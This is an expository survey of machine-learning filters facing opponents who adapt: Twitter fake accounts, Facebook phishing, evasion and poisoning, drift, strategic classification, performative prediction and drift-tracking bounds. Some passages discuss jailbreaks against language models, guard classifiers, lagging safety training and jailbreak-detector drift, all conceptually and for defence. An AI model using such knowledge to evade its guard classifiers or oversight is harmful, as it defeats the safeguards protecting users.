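# Models deployed against opponents who adapt faster than the models are retrained

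## Deployed models and opponents who adapt

Machine-learning models filter spam, detect malware, flag fraudulent payments and screen requests to chatbots. Unlike a model that forecasts electricity demand, these models receive some of their inputs from people who want them to be wrong. These opponents watch what the model blocks, change what they do and try again, while the model stays the same until its owner retrains it. Research on the problem began in the overlap between machine learning and computer security and has since spread to image recognition, text analysis and the study of networks, as Vorobeychik recounts in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Much of that research concerns one attack on one fixed model, but a deployed model faces a long series of attacks and is most vulnerable when its opponents change faster than its owner can retrain it.

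Twitter's filtering of fake accounts is an early, well-documented case. Over ten months in 2012 and 2013, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 merchants, at a median price of four cents each. They used these accounts to learn how the merchants' software signed up: the patterns in its invented names, the seconds it took to fill in the form, and the steps it skipped that a person would take. A filter built on these signs recognised 95% of the accounts they had bought. Twitter ran it over a year of past registrations and suspended the accounts it found. When the researchers then placed fresh orders, 90% of the accounts arrived already suspended, but two weeks later the figure had fallen to 54%.

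Some of that fall required no cleverness from the merchants, who could simply make new accounts because Twitter had not yet put the filter at the sign-up page. Thomas and colleagues say they never meant the filter to stay accurate against people who could react to it. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, gives a clearer example of opponents working round a filter. Phishers, who lure people to fake login pages to steal their passwords, were sending near-identical messages from stolen Facebook accounts, and a filter on the text caught the messages easily. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and spread the messages over several channels. Facebook's engineers turned to reports from users and to the internet addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to route their traffic through botnets, networks of hijacked computers.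 That campaign ended, but similar ones continued to appear.

### Errors, evasion and poisoning

A filter of this kind is a classifier, a function that takes a description x of an input and returns a label, here "malicious" or "benign". Most classifiers compute a score and flag any input whose score exceeds a threshold. The miss rate is the share of malicious inputs the classifier fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

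False alarm rates also have to be very low, because harmless inputs usually far outnumber hostile ones. If 1,000 of a million messages are hostile, a false alarm rate of 1% flags almost 10,000 harmless messages, about ten for every hostile one. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the same problem in the classifiers that screen its chatbot for hacking requests, since security researchers need much of what criminals ask for.

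Opponents can attack a classifier in two places. One attack, evasion, changes an input so that a finished model misjudges it. Vorobeychik gives the usual formal statement: starting from a hostile input x, find a change δ that gives x + δ the label the opponent wants, while the cost of the change, c(δ), stays within a budget ε. The cost matters because disguised malware must still run and a disguised scam must still persuade. Researchers mostly measure cost as a mathematical distance between the old input and the new one, which Vorobeychik concedes is a poor representation of the constraints on real attackers. Facebook's phishers could add punctuation easily, but new internet addresses cost them more. Only hostile senders change their inputs this way, because legitimate senders have no reason to disguise theirs.

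In a poisoning attack, the opponent alters the training data so that the next version of the model is worse, either overall or in some chosen respect. A released model is vulnerable to this only if it is retrained. One retrained every week on fresh traffic learns partly from material its opponents wrote. Stein and colleagues encountered a mild form of poisoning when attackers tried to manipulate the user reports that fed Facebook's classifiers. The engineers responded by weighing each reporter's reputation and limiting how often anyone could report.

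Label delay, the time between a model's decision and finding out whether it was right, makes both problems worse. The merchants selling Twitter accounts stockpiled them for months before sale, and an account that has never sent a message has no spam to detect. A classifier that approved such an account at sign-up would appear to have been correct for all those months. Stockpiling continues. In 2026 Meta reported about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was keeping for later use.

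Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers and legitimate users intend, including under pressure from opponents and after updates. For a spam filter this is close to having low error rates, but for a language model it covers far more. Developers of language models pursue it partly through safety training, which teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model ignore that training. Many operators therefore add a guard classifier, a separate and usually small model that screens the language model's inputs or outputs. Meta keeps such classifiers independent of the language model's training, so that a prompt that defeats the training still has to get past the classifier. A clumsy fix can also damage alignment, for example when a guard learns to block every question about malware, including those from people who defend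 against it.

### Natural and adversarial drift

The data a model receives after release rarely stay like its training data. This is generally called concept drift. *A survey on concept drift adaptation* applies the term mainly to a change in the relation between inputs and the quantity to predict. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, uses a wider definition that is more convenient here. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label y given the input. Drift is "virtual" when only P(x) changes, "real" when only P(y|x) changes, and "hybrid" when both change.

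Rewording an old scam causes virtual drift, because the classifier receives text it has seldom seen but that would always have counted as a scam. Most jailbreaks are like this, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assumes so by holding P(y|x) fixed. The assumption is reasonable for a detector that receives the whole prompt, but less reasonable for one that receives only a summary. For example, a sign-up filter might receive only the e-mail provider and the shape of the user name. Some combination of the two may be harmless for years, until sellers of fake accounts adopt it and most new accounts that fit it are fake. The description x is the same but its likely label has changed, which is real drift. How much real drift an opponent can cause therefore depends partly on how much information the model receives.

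Natural drift has causes unrelated to the model, such as new phone operating systems, changes in programmers' habits and new slang, so it does not speed up when a filter improves. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial drift, by contrast, as a function of the deployed model. An opponent with only an ordinary user's access sends in test inputs, sees which ones the system accepts, and shifts the real attack towards them. Each fix closes some gaps and sets off a new search for others. The paper adds that standard methods for detecting drift ignore its cause, which leaves them open to an opponent who also tries to evade the drift detector.

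Real records often mix adversarial and incidental drift. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They assumed that nobody in their data was trying to evade this detector. People wrote the jailbreaks to get past chatbots' safety training, so the drift was adversarial towards the chatbots but more or less incidental to the detector. People trying to evade the detector could presumably have raised its miss rate further and faster.

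### The update cycle

To repair a model, its owner has to notice the failure, collect and label examples of it, and then train, test and deploy a new version. Training is not always the slowest step.

Facebook's system was making 25 billion checks a day by March 2011, and its engineers could load new models and rules without restarting anything. In one phishing attack that Stein and colleagues plot hour by hour, detecting the campaign took most of the time. The system detected it in the eighth hour, applied a first response immediately, and then improved that response. In other settings labelling is the bottleneck, because people have to read the examples. Piet and colleagues avoided this by having their detector label new prompts and retraining it weekly on those labels, which worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed gradually. If a classifier's features, the measurable properties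 on which it bases its decision, no longer separate attacks from normal traffic, the owner needs new ones, which Sethi and colleagues count among the slow and expensive repairs.

Testing a filter can delay its deployment by days, but it reduces the risk of locking out real users on a large scale. Before suspending the fake accounts, Twitter's staff checked the filter's output by hand and tuned the filter. They then suspended accounts in batches of ten thousand and a hundred thousand before suspending the rest, tracking at each step how many owners asked for their accounts back. Only 0.08% did, and 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts.

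Training a large language model is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues note that the safety training in deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Meta also puts new models through capability evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack the model before outsiders can. An operator can put a guard classifier in front of the language model and update the classifier more quickly, but each update takes resources, which limits how often even a small model can change.

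### Two clocks

Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. In Attack, the evasion works and nobody has noticed. In Detect, the defender has noticed and is preparing a response. In Defense, the response works and the attacker has not yet realised it. In Mutate, the attacker is looking for a way round it. Attack and Detect together make up the response time r, which is how long the defender needs to put a working fix into service once an evasion is in use. Defense and Mutate make up the adaptation time a, which is how long the attacker needs to find an evasion that works after an update.

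The defender wants to shorten its own response time, r, and lengthen the attacker's adaptation time, a. User reports and fast deployment shorten r. To lengthen a, Facebook hid its responses. For example, it let a suspected phishing account keep seeing its own messages after removing them for everyone else. It also favoured signals that are hard for attackers to change, such as internet addresses rather than wording.

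One full round lasts a + r days, and the evasion works for r of them. The exposure, meaning the share of time during which an evasion works and no fix is in service, is therefore

exposure = r / (a + r).

In an invented example, an opponent needs 10 days after each fix to find a new evasion. A defender who takes 20 days to respond is exposed for 20/30 of the time, or 67%, while one who takes a single day is exposed for 1/11 of the time, or 9%. Both use the same classifier, which misses 5% of attacks while a fix holds and 80% while it does not. The average miss rate is 5% × (1 − exposure) + 80% × exposure, or 55% for the slow defender and about 12% for the fast one. The table adds an opponent who needs only one day.

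| Adaptation time a | Response time r | Exposure | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 67% | 55% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 9% | 12% |
| 1 day | 20 days | 95% | 76% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% | 43% |
| 1 day | 2.4 hours | 9% | 12% |

Only the ratio of r to a matters, so if opponents become ten times faster, the defender must also become ten times faster to do as well as before. The two times can vary between rounds. Over many rounds, the formula still gives the right long-run share if we use the average of each.

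Because attacks on Facebook spread quickly, Stein and colleagues concluded that quick detection and response can matter more than accuracy. They would rather have a 2% false alarm rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. This reasoning is sound where attacks spread that fast, but harder to defend where a false alarm means someone loses their bank account.

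In electronic warfare, one side uses radars, radios and guided missiles, and the other tries to blind or deceive them. It is a useful comparison because historical records show how long each side took to respond to the other. However, radars and jammers were mostly not learned models, so fixes usually involved redesigning equipment or changing its settings, not retraining a model.

A defender cannot always improve one clock without harming the other. Sethi and colleagues show this with a toy classifier that sees two yes-or-no features. Legitimate traffic has both features and known attacks have neither. A lenient rule accepts anything with at least one feature. If an attack gets through with only one, the defender can recover by requiring both. If it has both, no retraining on these features can distinguish it from legitimate traffic. A strict rule requires both features from the start, which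 cuts the chance that a random guess succeeds from three in four to one in four. But every attack that succeeds then has both features, so retraining on them cannot stop it. The strict rule therefore lengthens both a and r. An opponent who learns from each probe would get past it sooner than one who guesses at random.

The exposure formula assumes one opponent, while a real filter faces many at once, each with its own adaptation time. It also assumes that a fix is complete on the day it arrives, and it omits both the false alarms that a hurried fix may cause and poisoning, where the update itself does the harm. Finally, it measures exposure in days, although attacks are what matter. If the opponent sends ten times as much hostile traffic while an evasion works, the defender with a 10-day opponent and a 1-day response misses 43% of attacks, not 12%.

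The assumption that the opponent starts searching only after a fix is also doubtful. An opponent with a second evasion in reserve can switch to it the day the first one fails, which brings a close to zero and exposure close to 100% for as long as the reserve lasts. On the other hand, Stein and colleagues hold that attacks end when they are no longer profitable, whereas the formula assumes that the rounds continue forever. An opponent may also save a good evasion until it is most valuable, and a defender who expects this may choose a different model from the start. Game theory studies choices like these, in which each side plans around the other.

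## Which side moves first when both sides adapt

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner gains from each correct decision and loses from each error, and may count blocking an honest message as far worse than missing a spam. The spammer gains when a message gets through and loses something with each change made to disguise it. A sensible spammer therefore looks for the set of changes that gets a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the message is worth.

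They tested the idea on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Their filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as though words occurred independently of one another. It missed 94 of the spam messages. A simulated spammer then added up to 20 words typical of honest mail to each spam message and got all 481 through. Next, they gave the filter a model of the spammer, which it used to estimate how likely it was that each incoming message was a disguised version of a different one. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no honest mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the original filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164, still more than the 94 missed before the spammer adapted.

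The new filter had a large advantage because it had access to the spammer's costs and could compute which disguise the spammer would choose. The spammer knew the original filter exactly, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep taking turns, and neither settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer filled its messages with words typical of legitimate mail, so the retrained filter stopped counting those words as evidence that a message was legitimate. The spammer then dropped them, the next filter counted them again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

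### Committing to a filter in advance

In those rounds each player reacted to the other's last move. A defender can instead plan for the opponent's reaction before deploying anything. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it before choosing its own. The follower's best response is the action that serves it best given the leader's action. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best choice when it expects a best response. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Brückner and Scheffer with one of the first such models, built in 2011 with spam filtering in mind.

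Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave a more general version. The defender publishes a classifier f, which returns +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Changing an input from x to y costs c(x, y). The opponent's best response is the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

An opponent values acceptance 2 more than rejection, so it changes a rejected input only if reaching an acceptable version costs less than 2. The defender succeeds when its decision on the altered input is correct for the original.

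An invented example shows what planning ahead involves. A filter gives each message a whole-number score and blocks anything above 6. Honest mail scores 0 to 6 and spam scores 7 to 10, so the filter makes no errors until spammers react. Spammers can lower a message's score by up to 2, so spam that scored 7 or 8 can now get through with a score of 6, while spam that scored 9 or 10 is still blocked. If the filter instead blocks everything above 4, no spam gets through, because the lowest score it can reach is 5.

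| Filter blocks scores above | Spam that gets through | Honest mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 and 8 | none |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | none | 5 and 6 |

The stricter threshold burdens honest senders whose mail scores 5 or 6. They might rewrite their messages to get under it, but that takes effort they didn't need to make before. Research on strategic classification calls this effort the social burden, which *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes as the least effort a qualified person must make to be accepted.

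Whether 4 is the right choice depends on how bad each error is. Suppose there is one message at each score, and the owner counts a missed spam as three times as bad as a blocked honest message. Thresholds of 6, 5 and 4 then give total losses of 6, 4 and 2, so a defender who plans ahead picks 4. Dalvi and colleagues weighted the errors the other way, counting a blocked honest message as at least ten times as bad as a missed spam. With that weighting, the defender should stay at 6 and accept the missed spam.

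The best threshold is easy to find for a single score, but Hardt and colleagues proved that with many features and general costs, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable (NP-hard). They found an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is a value for the end state minus a value for the starting state, or zero if that is negative. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* objects that, for any two inputs, such a cost is zero in at least one direction. That is reasonable for a single spam score, since a spammer can make a message look more like spam at no cost, but it is odd for two quite different messages. Vorobeychik suspects that mathematical convenience explains the choice.

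The method nevertheless worked with rough estimates when Hardt and colleagues tested it on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They deliberately made their estimates of the costs and the amount of disguise somewhat inaccurate, and the method still beat a standard classifier, even when spammers disguised their reviews only a little.

### When repeated retraining settles down

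Many operators retrain on their latest data without trying to predict what opponents will do next. In the spam example, with missed spam weighted three times as heavily, this makes the threshold cycle. At a threshold of 6, disguised spam scores 6, so retraining lowers the threshold to 5. Spam that would score 7 undisguised now scores 5, and retraining lowers the threshold to 4. At 4 no disguise works, so spammers stop disguising their mail and it again scores 7 to 10. The latest data now have a clean gap between honest mail and spam, and retraining puts the threshold back at 6. The average loss over the three thresholds is 4 per round, twice the loss from keeping the threshold at 4.

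Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out in *Performative Prediction* (2020) when retraining escapes such cycles. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use, and the model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). In strategic classification, the model with the lowest performative risk is the defender's Stackelberg equilibrium. A model is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) returns the same model.

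Their condition involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the training loss can change as the data or the model changes. The curvature γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

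*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. The spam filter fails the test because a tiny change in its threshold can make a disguise worthless, which makes the spam's scores suddenly jump by 2.

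A defender whose model barely changes from one retraining to the next may still have settled on a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, if the loss also changes only gradually with the data, every stable model lies within a fixed distance of the best one, but that distance can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all, even though the condition for convergence holds.

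Two papers from 2026 relax the condition. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers the case where only part of the data reacts to the model. If at least half never reacts, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. This helps spam filters, because most mail is legitimate and changes little in response to the filter, but a model that settles mainly on legitimate mail may still miss a lot of spam. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) needs no assumption about how people react. Its method retrains on all past data and then chooses at random among the resulting models. On average, no single model would have done much better on the data that this mixture produces. This guarantees stability, but a stable mixture can still have a high loss.

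Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model always leads to the same data. This assumption fails when opponents learn. If a spam filter is brought back after a year, for example, spammers remember how to beat it. Farina and Perdomo extend the earlier result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. The basic retraining results still assume that people have finished reacting to one model before the defender trains the next, which is doubtful when both sides adapt at similar speeds.

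### How relative speed decides who leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both sides learn gradually. The defender chooses a model θ, and the opponents' combined behaviour is μ. The defender's average loss is L(μ, θ) and the opponents' is R(μ, θ), and each side wants its own loss to be low. The opponents' best response to a model is μ_BR(θ), and the defender's best response to their behaviour is θ_BR(μ). There are then two possible equilibria:

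- If the defender leads, it picks the θ that minimises L(μ_BR(θ), θ).
- If the opponents lead, they pick the μ that minimises R(μ, θ_BR(μ)).

Suppose time is divided into epochs, in each of which the slower side updates once and the faster side then updates τ times. If τ is large, the faster side comes close to its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore has to anticipate a full reaction when it chooses its update, which is the leader's problem. The role of leader falls to whichever side is slower, so in this sense it is not a privilege. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that stays in place for months, which spammers can study and defeat. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers do better to write messages that the next filter will let through.

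Their main theorem has a part for each case. A slower defender can reach its equilibrium without knowing the opponents' costs. In each epoch it deploys a model with small random changes, waits for the opponents to adapt, measures its loss and adjusts the model. This works if L(μ_BR(θ), θ) is a convex function of θ, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, and if the opponents learn to do about as well on average as the best fixed behaviour. The guarantee is weak because the bound on the average excess loss after T epochs is proportional to T to the power −1/4, so halving it takes sixteen times as many epochs. For a defender who updates monthly, that could mean years of experiments on a live system.

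A defender that adapts faster than its opponents only has to keep retraining until its model fits their current behaviour. If the opponents learn to take this retraining into account, both sides' average losses then approach their values at the equilibrium in which the opponents move first.

In the spam example, a fast filter does better than a slow one. Missed spam again counts three times as much as blocked honest mail. The fast filter finds a threshold that blocks any disguise before the spammers benefit from it. Disguises then take effort and gain nothing, so spammers do best to leave their mail undisguised. The fast filter can keep its threshold at 6 and make no errors, whereas the slow filter had to keep its threshold at 4 and block honest mail as a precaution. This limiting case ignores any spam that gets through while the filter is catching up.

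### When both sides prefer the opponents to lead

Zrnic and colleagues also found that opponents can gain from being the slower side. Their simplest case is linear regression, in which a defender predicts an outcome from a feature that people can raise to get a more favorable prediction. With one feature, whose variance and true weight are both 1, the defender's best weight when everyone raises the feature by μ is 1/(1 + μ²).

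Suppose people can raise the feature by up to 2. If they move after the defender, they all raise it by 2. The defender expects this and sets the weight at 1/5, so people gain 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. If they move first, they do better to raise it by only 1. The feature then stays useful enough for the defender to settle on a weight of 1/2, so people gain 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. The defender's avoidable loss also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25.

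The size of this effect is partly due to the regression having no constant term, which means the defender cannot subtract an increase that everyone makes. With a constant term, the defender would do equally well whether it moved first or second.

The logistic regression setting, where the classifier turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, is closer to a real filter because only people with the unfavourable label change their inputs. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the opponents lead, and in some of their simulations both do strictly better. The difference between the two orders of play was largest when hostile inputs were common and opponents could change them a lot. When nine inputs in ten were honest, the equilibrium was the same whichever side led. Most filters receive far more harmless than hostile input, so many would probably gain little from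 letting opponents lead.

If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, whatever one gains the other loses. Following is then never worse than leading for either side, so both have a reason to adapt quickly.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorems give the clearest results when one side adapts much faster than the other. For a slower defender, Zrnic and colleagues show that a moderate, fixed gap is enough if the opponents improve steadily and carry on from where they left off. For a faster defender, they prove the result only as τ grows without limit. Their simulations used 100 or 200 fast updates per epoch and ran for 50,000 epochs, which would take about 960 years at one epoch a week. A defender and opponents who both change daily fit neither case. In a simulation from *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (2023), similar speeds produced behaviour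 between the two extremes, and the population shifted most when the classifier was the slow side.

The assumption of a unique best response is also doubtful. A spammer may have several equally easy disguises, and a defender who cannot tell which will appear has to guard against all of them.

Zrnic and colleagues assume that the opponents' speed is fixed and that the defender can estimate it from changes in the data. But opponents who hold back an evasion look slower than they are, and a filter may update faster than most of its opponents adapt but slower than the one that matters. Zrnic and colleagues acknowledge that opponents might choose their own speed. If both sides preferred to lead, each might delay its updates to become the slower one, possibly until they stopped interacting.

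Zrnic and colleagues let the defender choose how fast it updates, which suits the large online platforms they have in mind but not every defender. A company might update a guard classifier faster than most people write new jailbreaks, while the safety training of the language model behind it lags by months. The company would then be the follower with its classifier and the leader with its language model. Developers control both speeds when they run both players themselves. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), which treats alignment training as a Stackelberg game, makes the follower learn faster so that the leader works from more accurate estimates.

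*Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) lets the players negotiate who leads during play, which seems better suited to cooperating systems than to spammers. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) considers a fully strategic follower whose type the leader does not know. It shows that learning still improves the leader's results on average, although earlier theory had suggested that a leader could learn little from such a follower.

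The most direct challenge comes from *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), which models many lenders and many loan applicants. Lenders choose a moderate or a strict threshold, good applicants decide whether to spend effort on a stronger application, and bad applicants decide whether to fake one or honestly improve. Strategies that do better than average become more common. In one setting, when both sides adapted at the same speed, 30% of starting points led to the lenders' worst outcome, in which moderate lenders accept every fake. That share rose to 52% when lenders adapted five times faster.

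The payoffs suggest that this happens because strict lenders turn away good applicants who have not made the extra effort. While many such applicants remain, lenders profit by becoming moderate, and fast lenders do so before the good applicants have adapted. Those applicants then have no reason to make the effort, and any lender who turned strict would lose their business. Couto and colleagues think their result may differ from Zrnic and colleagues' because there are many defenders. The lenders also copy whatever is currently profitable, so adapting faster helps them little when it makes them settle into a bad outcome sooner.

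### Defending from the slower side

A defender that cannot adapt faster than its opponents has to move first, and should choose a model by its expected loss after they react. Past attacks are a poor guide to that loss because opponents aimed them at a different model. The defender has to estimate which changes its opponents are able to make, and test each candidate model against the change that would benefit them most. Staged contests between attackers and defenders can show how realistic those estimates are. If the defender is unsure of its estimates, Hardt and colleagues suggest blending the classifier designed to anticipate opponents' reactions with an ordinary one. In their tests, this often kept good accuracy and much of the resistance to opponents' changes.

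A defense that works can also look unnecessary in later data. In the spam example, a threshold of 4 makes disguises pointless, so spammers stop using them and the threshold looks too strict. A defender that retrains only on recent mail would raise it to 6 and let the spam back in, unless it knew why the disguises had vanished and kept the threshold at 4.

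## How fast the data can change before retraining fails

The game models mostly leave out the fact that opponents keep changing what they send while the defender collects the labelled examples it needs to learn from. Learning theorists have studied how fast the correct answers can change before no method of retraining can keep up. Their results are worst-case bounds with loose or unstated constants, so they are better for showing how error grows with the speed of change than for predicting a particular filter's error rate.

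### Tracking a moving target

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied a learner that predicts labels while the rule that assigns them changes. At each step, the learner receives one random input, predicts its label and then finds out the correct one. The rule may change before the next step, but the old and new rules can disagree on at most a share Δ of inputs, so Δ is the most the rule can drift per labelled example. The goal is to keep the learner's probability of error at or below ε.

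The drift a filter can tolerate depends on how flexible its rules are. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. A filter that adds up n weighted features and compares the total with a threshold has d = n + 1. A more flexible filter can describe more kinds of attack, but it needs more examples to choose among its rules.

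Helmbold and Long's method keeps only the most recent examples, a number proportional to (d/ε) × ln(1/ε), and uses the rule that gets the fewest of them wrong. Up to a constant factor, it reaches the target error if

Δ ≤ ε² / (d ln(1/ε)).

Finding that rule can take too much computing, so Helmbold and Long also gave a faster method that tolerates less drift, with d² in place of d. For weighted-sum filters, they proved that no method can tolerate drift of more than a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) credits Long with a later method that reaches ε²/d. The lowest error a defender can guarantee is therefore proportional to √(dΔ), so four times the drift doubles the error.

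The proof of the limit uses the example of water trucks driving down dusty roads, one truck per road. Each truck is equally likely to be spraying or empty, and the learner has to predict whether randomly chosen spots are wet. Spots ahead of a truck are dry. After checking one spot behind a truck, the learner can predict the rest of that road. But its prediction for the first spot behind each truck has only a 50% chance of being right, however much earlier data it has. A filter is in a similar position when it first encounters a new kind of attack.

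The constant in this limit is about 55. For a filter with 100 weighted features and a target error of 5%, that gives a Δ of 0.14%. If the correct rule can change on that share of inputs between consecutive labelled examples, no method can guarantee the target error.

Since Δ is the drift per labelled example, a defender can reduce it by labelling more. If the rule changes by D per day and the defender labels N examples a day, Δ is D/N. If opponents move twice as fast, the defender must label twice as many examples to keep the same guarantee, and halving the error takes four times as many. Hanneke and colleagues found a method that needs fewer labels for weighted-sum filters whose inputs are spread evenly in all directions. It mostly requests labels for inputs near the filter's current boundary, where the filter is least certain. That could be risky against opponents, since an evasion that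 the filter classifies as harmless with high confidence would rarely get a label.

These bounds allow less drift for filters than they appear to, because ε is the error rate over all inputs. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, a filter that blocks nothing has an error rate of only 0.1%. To guarantee through ε alone that the filter misses at most a tenth of attacks, the defender needs an ε of 0.01%. The tolerable drift is proportional to the square of ε, so this tenfold reduction in ε reduces the tolerable drift a hundredfold.

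In both papers, an adversary can choose the worst possible sequence of rules, but must choose all of it before the learner sees any data. The guarantees therefore cover malicious changes within the drift limit, but not an opponent who waits to see which examples the learner received. Helmbold and Long contrast their model with work by Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, whose adversary knows the earlier examples.

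Drift can also limit accuracy when the correct labels never change, as when spammers reword an old scam. Bartlett's *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (1992) studied a fixed rule with a changing mix of inputs. Its upper bound on the error first falls in proportion to d/t, where t is the number of examples. However many more examples are collected, the bound then levels off at a value proportional to d^(2/3) × U^(1/2), where U is the limit on how fast the mix can change.

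### How much old data to keep

A defender that trains on a long history uses examples that no longer reflect what its opponents do. If it trains only on the last few examples, chance has a large effect on which rule looks best. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, express this trade-off in a formula. Labels may now be noisy and no available rule has to be perfect, so the error is the excess over the best available rule. If the defender trains on the m most recent examples, its error is at most proportional to

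√(d/m) + mΔ.

The first term is the noise from having few examples. The second is the staleness of the data, because the distribution can move by Δ at each of the m steps. Take d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, with the constants set to 1:

| Examples kept, m | Noise, √(d/m) | Staleness, mΔ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

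Up to a constant factor, the best window is (d/Δ²)^(1/3) examples, which is 1,000 here, and the resulting error is proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). If the data change eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its size and the error doubles. Allowing noisy labels and imperfect rules makes the tolerable drift proportional to ε³/d instead of ε²/d. For a target error of 5%, this limit is twenty times stricter, ignoring constants.

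Label delay makes this worse. The theory assumes that the learner sees each correct label before making the next prediction. If labels arrive a month late, even the newest labeled example is a month old, whatever training window is used.

The formula for the best window requires Δ, which a defender rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal's method chooses a window without estimating the drift. It starts with one example and keeps doubling the window. At each window size m, it compares the newest m examples with the newest 2m, looking for any rule whose error rate differs noticeably between the two sets. If it finds one, the data have probably drifted, so it stops at m. The threshold for a noticeable difference shrinks as the window grows, because larger samples are less noisy.

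For many classifiers, the defender can make this comparison with an ordinary training run. The defender flips the labels of the newer half of the 2m examples and trains on all of them. If the two halves follow the same pattern, no rule can fit both the original and the flipped labels well, so a good fit means the pattern has changed.

This method does as well as one given the best window in advance, up to a constant factor and a very small extra term. Mazzetto and Upfal also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their method can keep more data than one given only Δ, for example when small changes keep reversing and old examples stay similar to current ones. But finding the best-fitting rule is computationally hard for many kinds of classifier, so in practice the comparison may have to be approximate. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*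 (2024) also estimates the noise from the data, which gives tighter guarantees for some distributions.

Adaptive windows help less when opponents switch to a new evasion overnight and most older examples become misleading. To bring the noise term down to ε, the defender needs about d/ε² fresh examples. With d = 10 and ε = 5%, that is 4,000 examples, or eight days of labeling at 500 a day. Opponents who need only two days to find the next evasion will have switched again by then. A defender can often respond sooner by slightly adjusting its existing model, because it then chooses among far fewer rules and d is smaller.

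### A budget for the total change

A limit on the change at each step doesn't suit opponents who do nothing for months and then change everything at once. Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni considered several alternatives in *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*, including changes that are rare but arbitrarily large. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) limited only the total change in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*.

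In this model, a decision maker chooses an action in each of T periods, incurs a loss, and receives noisy information about how the loss would change if it adjusted the action. For a filter, the action could be a setting of its weights. The loss function may change between periods, and the size of a change is the largest difference it makes to the loss of any action. The variation budget V_T caps the sum of these sizes over all T periods. Regret is the decision maker's total loss minus that of someone who knows every loss function in advance and always picks the best action.

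If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the worst-case regret of every method, and the average excess cost per period never disappears. If the budget grows more slowly than T, the average excess can shrink to zero. For convex costs, the lowest achievable regret grows as

V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Dividing by T gives an average excess proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3), the same cube root as in the window trade-off. A learner can achieve this by restarting from scratch every (T/V_T)^(2/3) periods. Over 1,000 days, a budget of 1 means restarting every 100 days, a budget of 8 every 25 days and a budget of 125 every 4 days. The learner can also avoid restarts by making larger adjustments when the budget is larger. Standard schedules, which shrink the adjustments over time, may perform poorly because the learner becomes too slow to follow a change.

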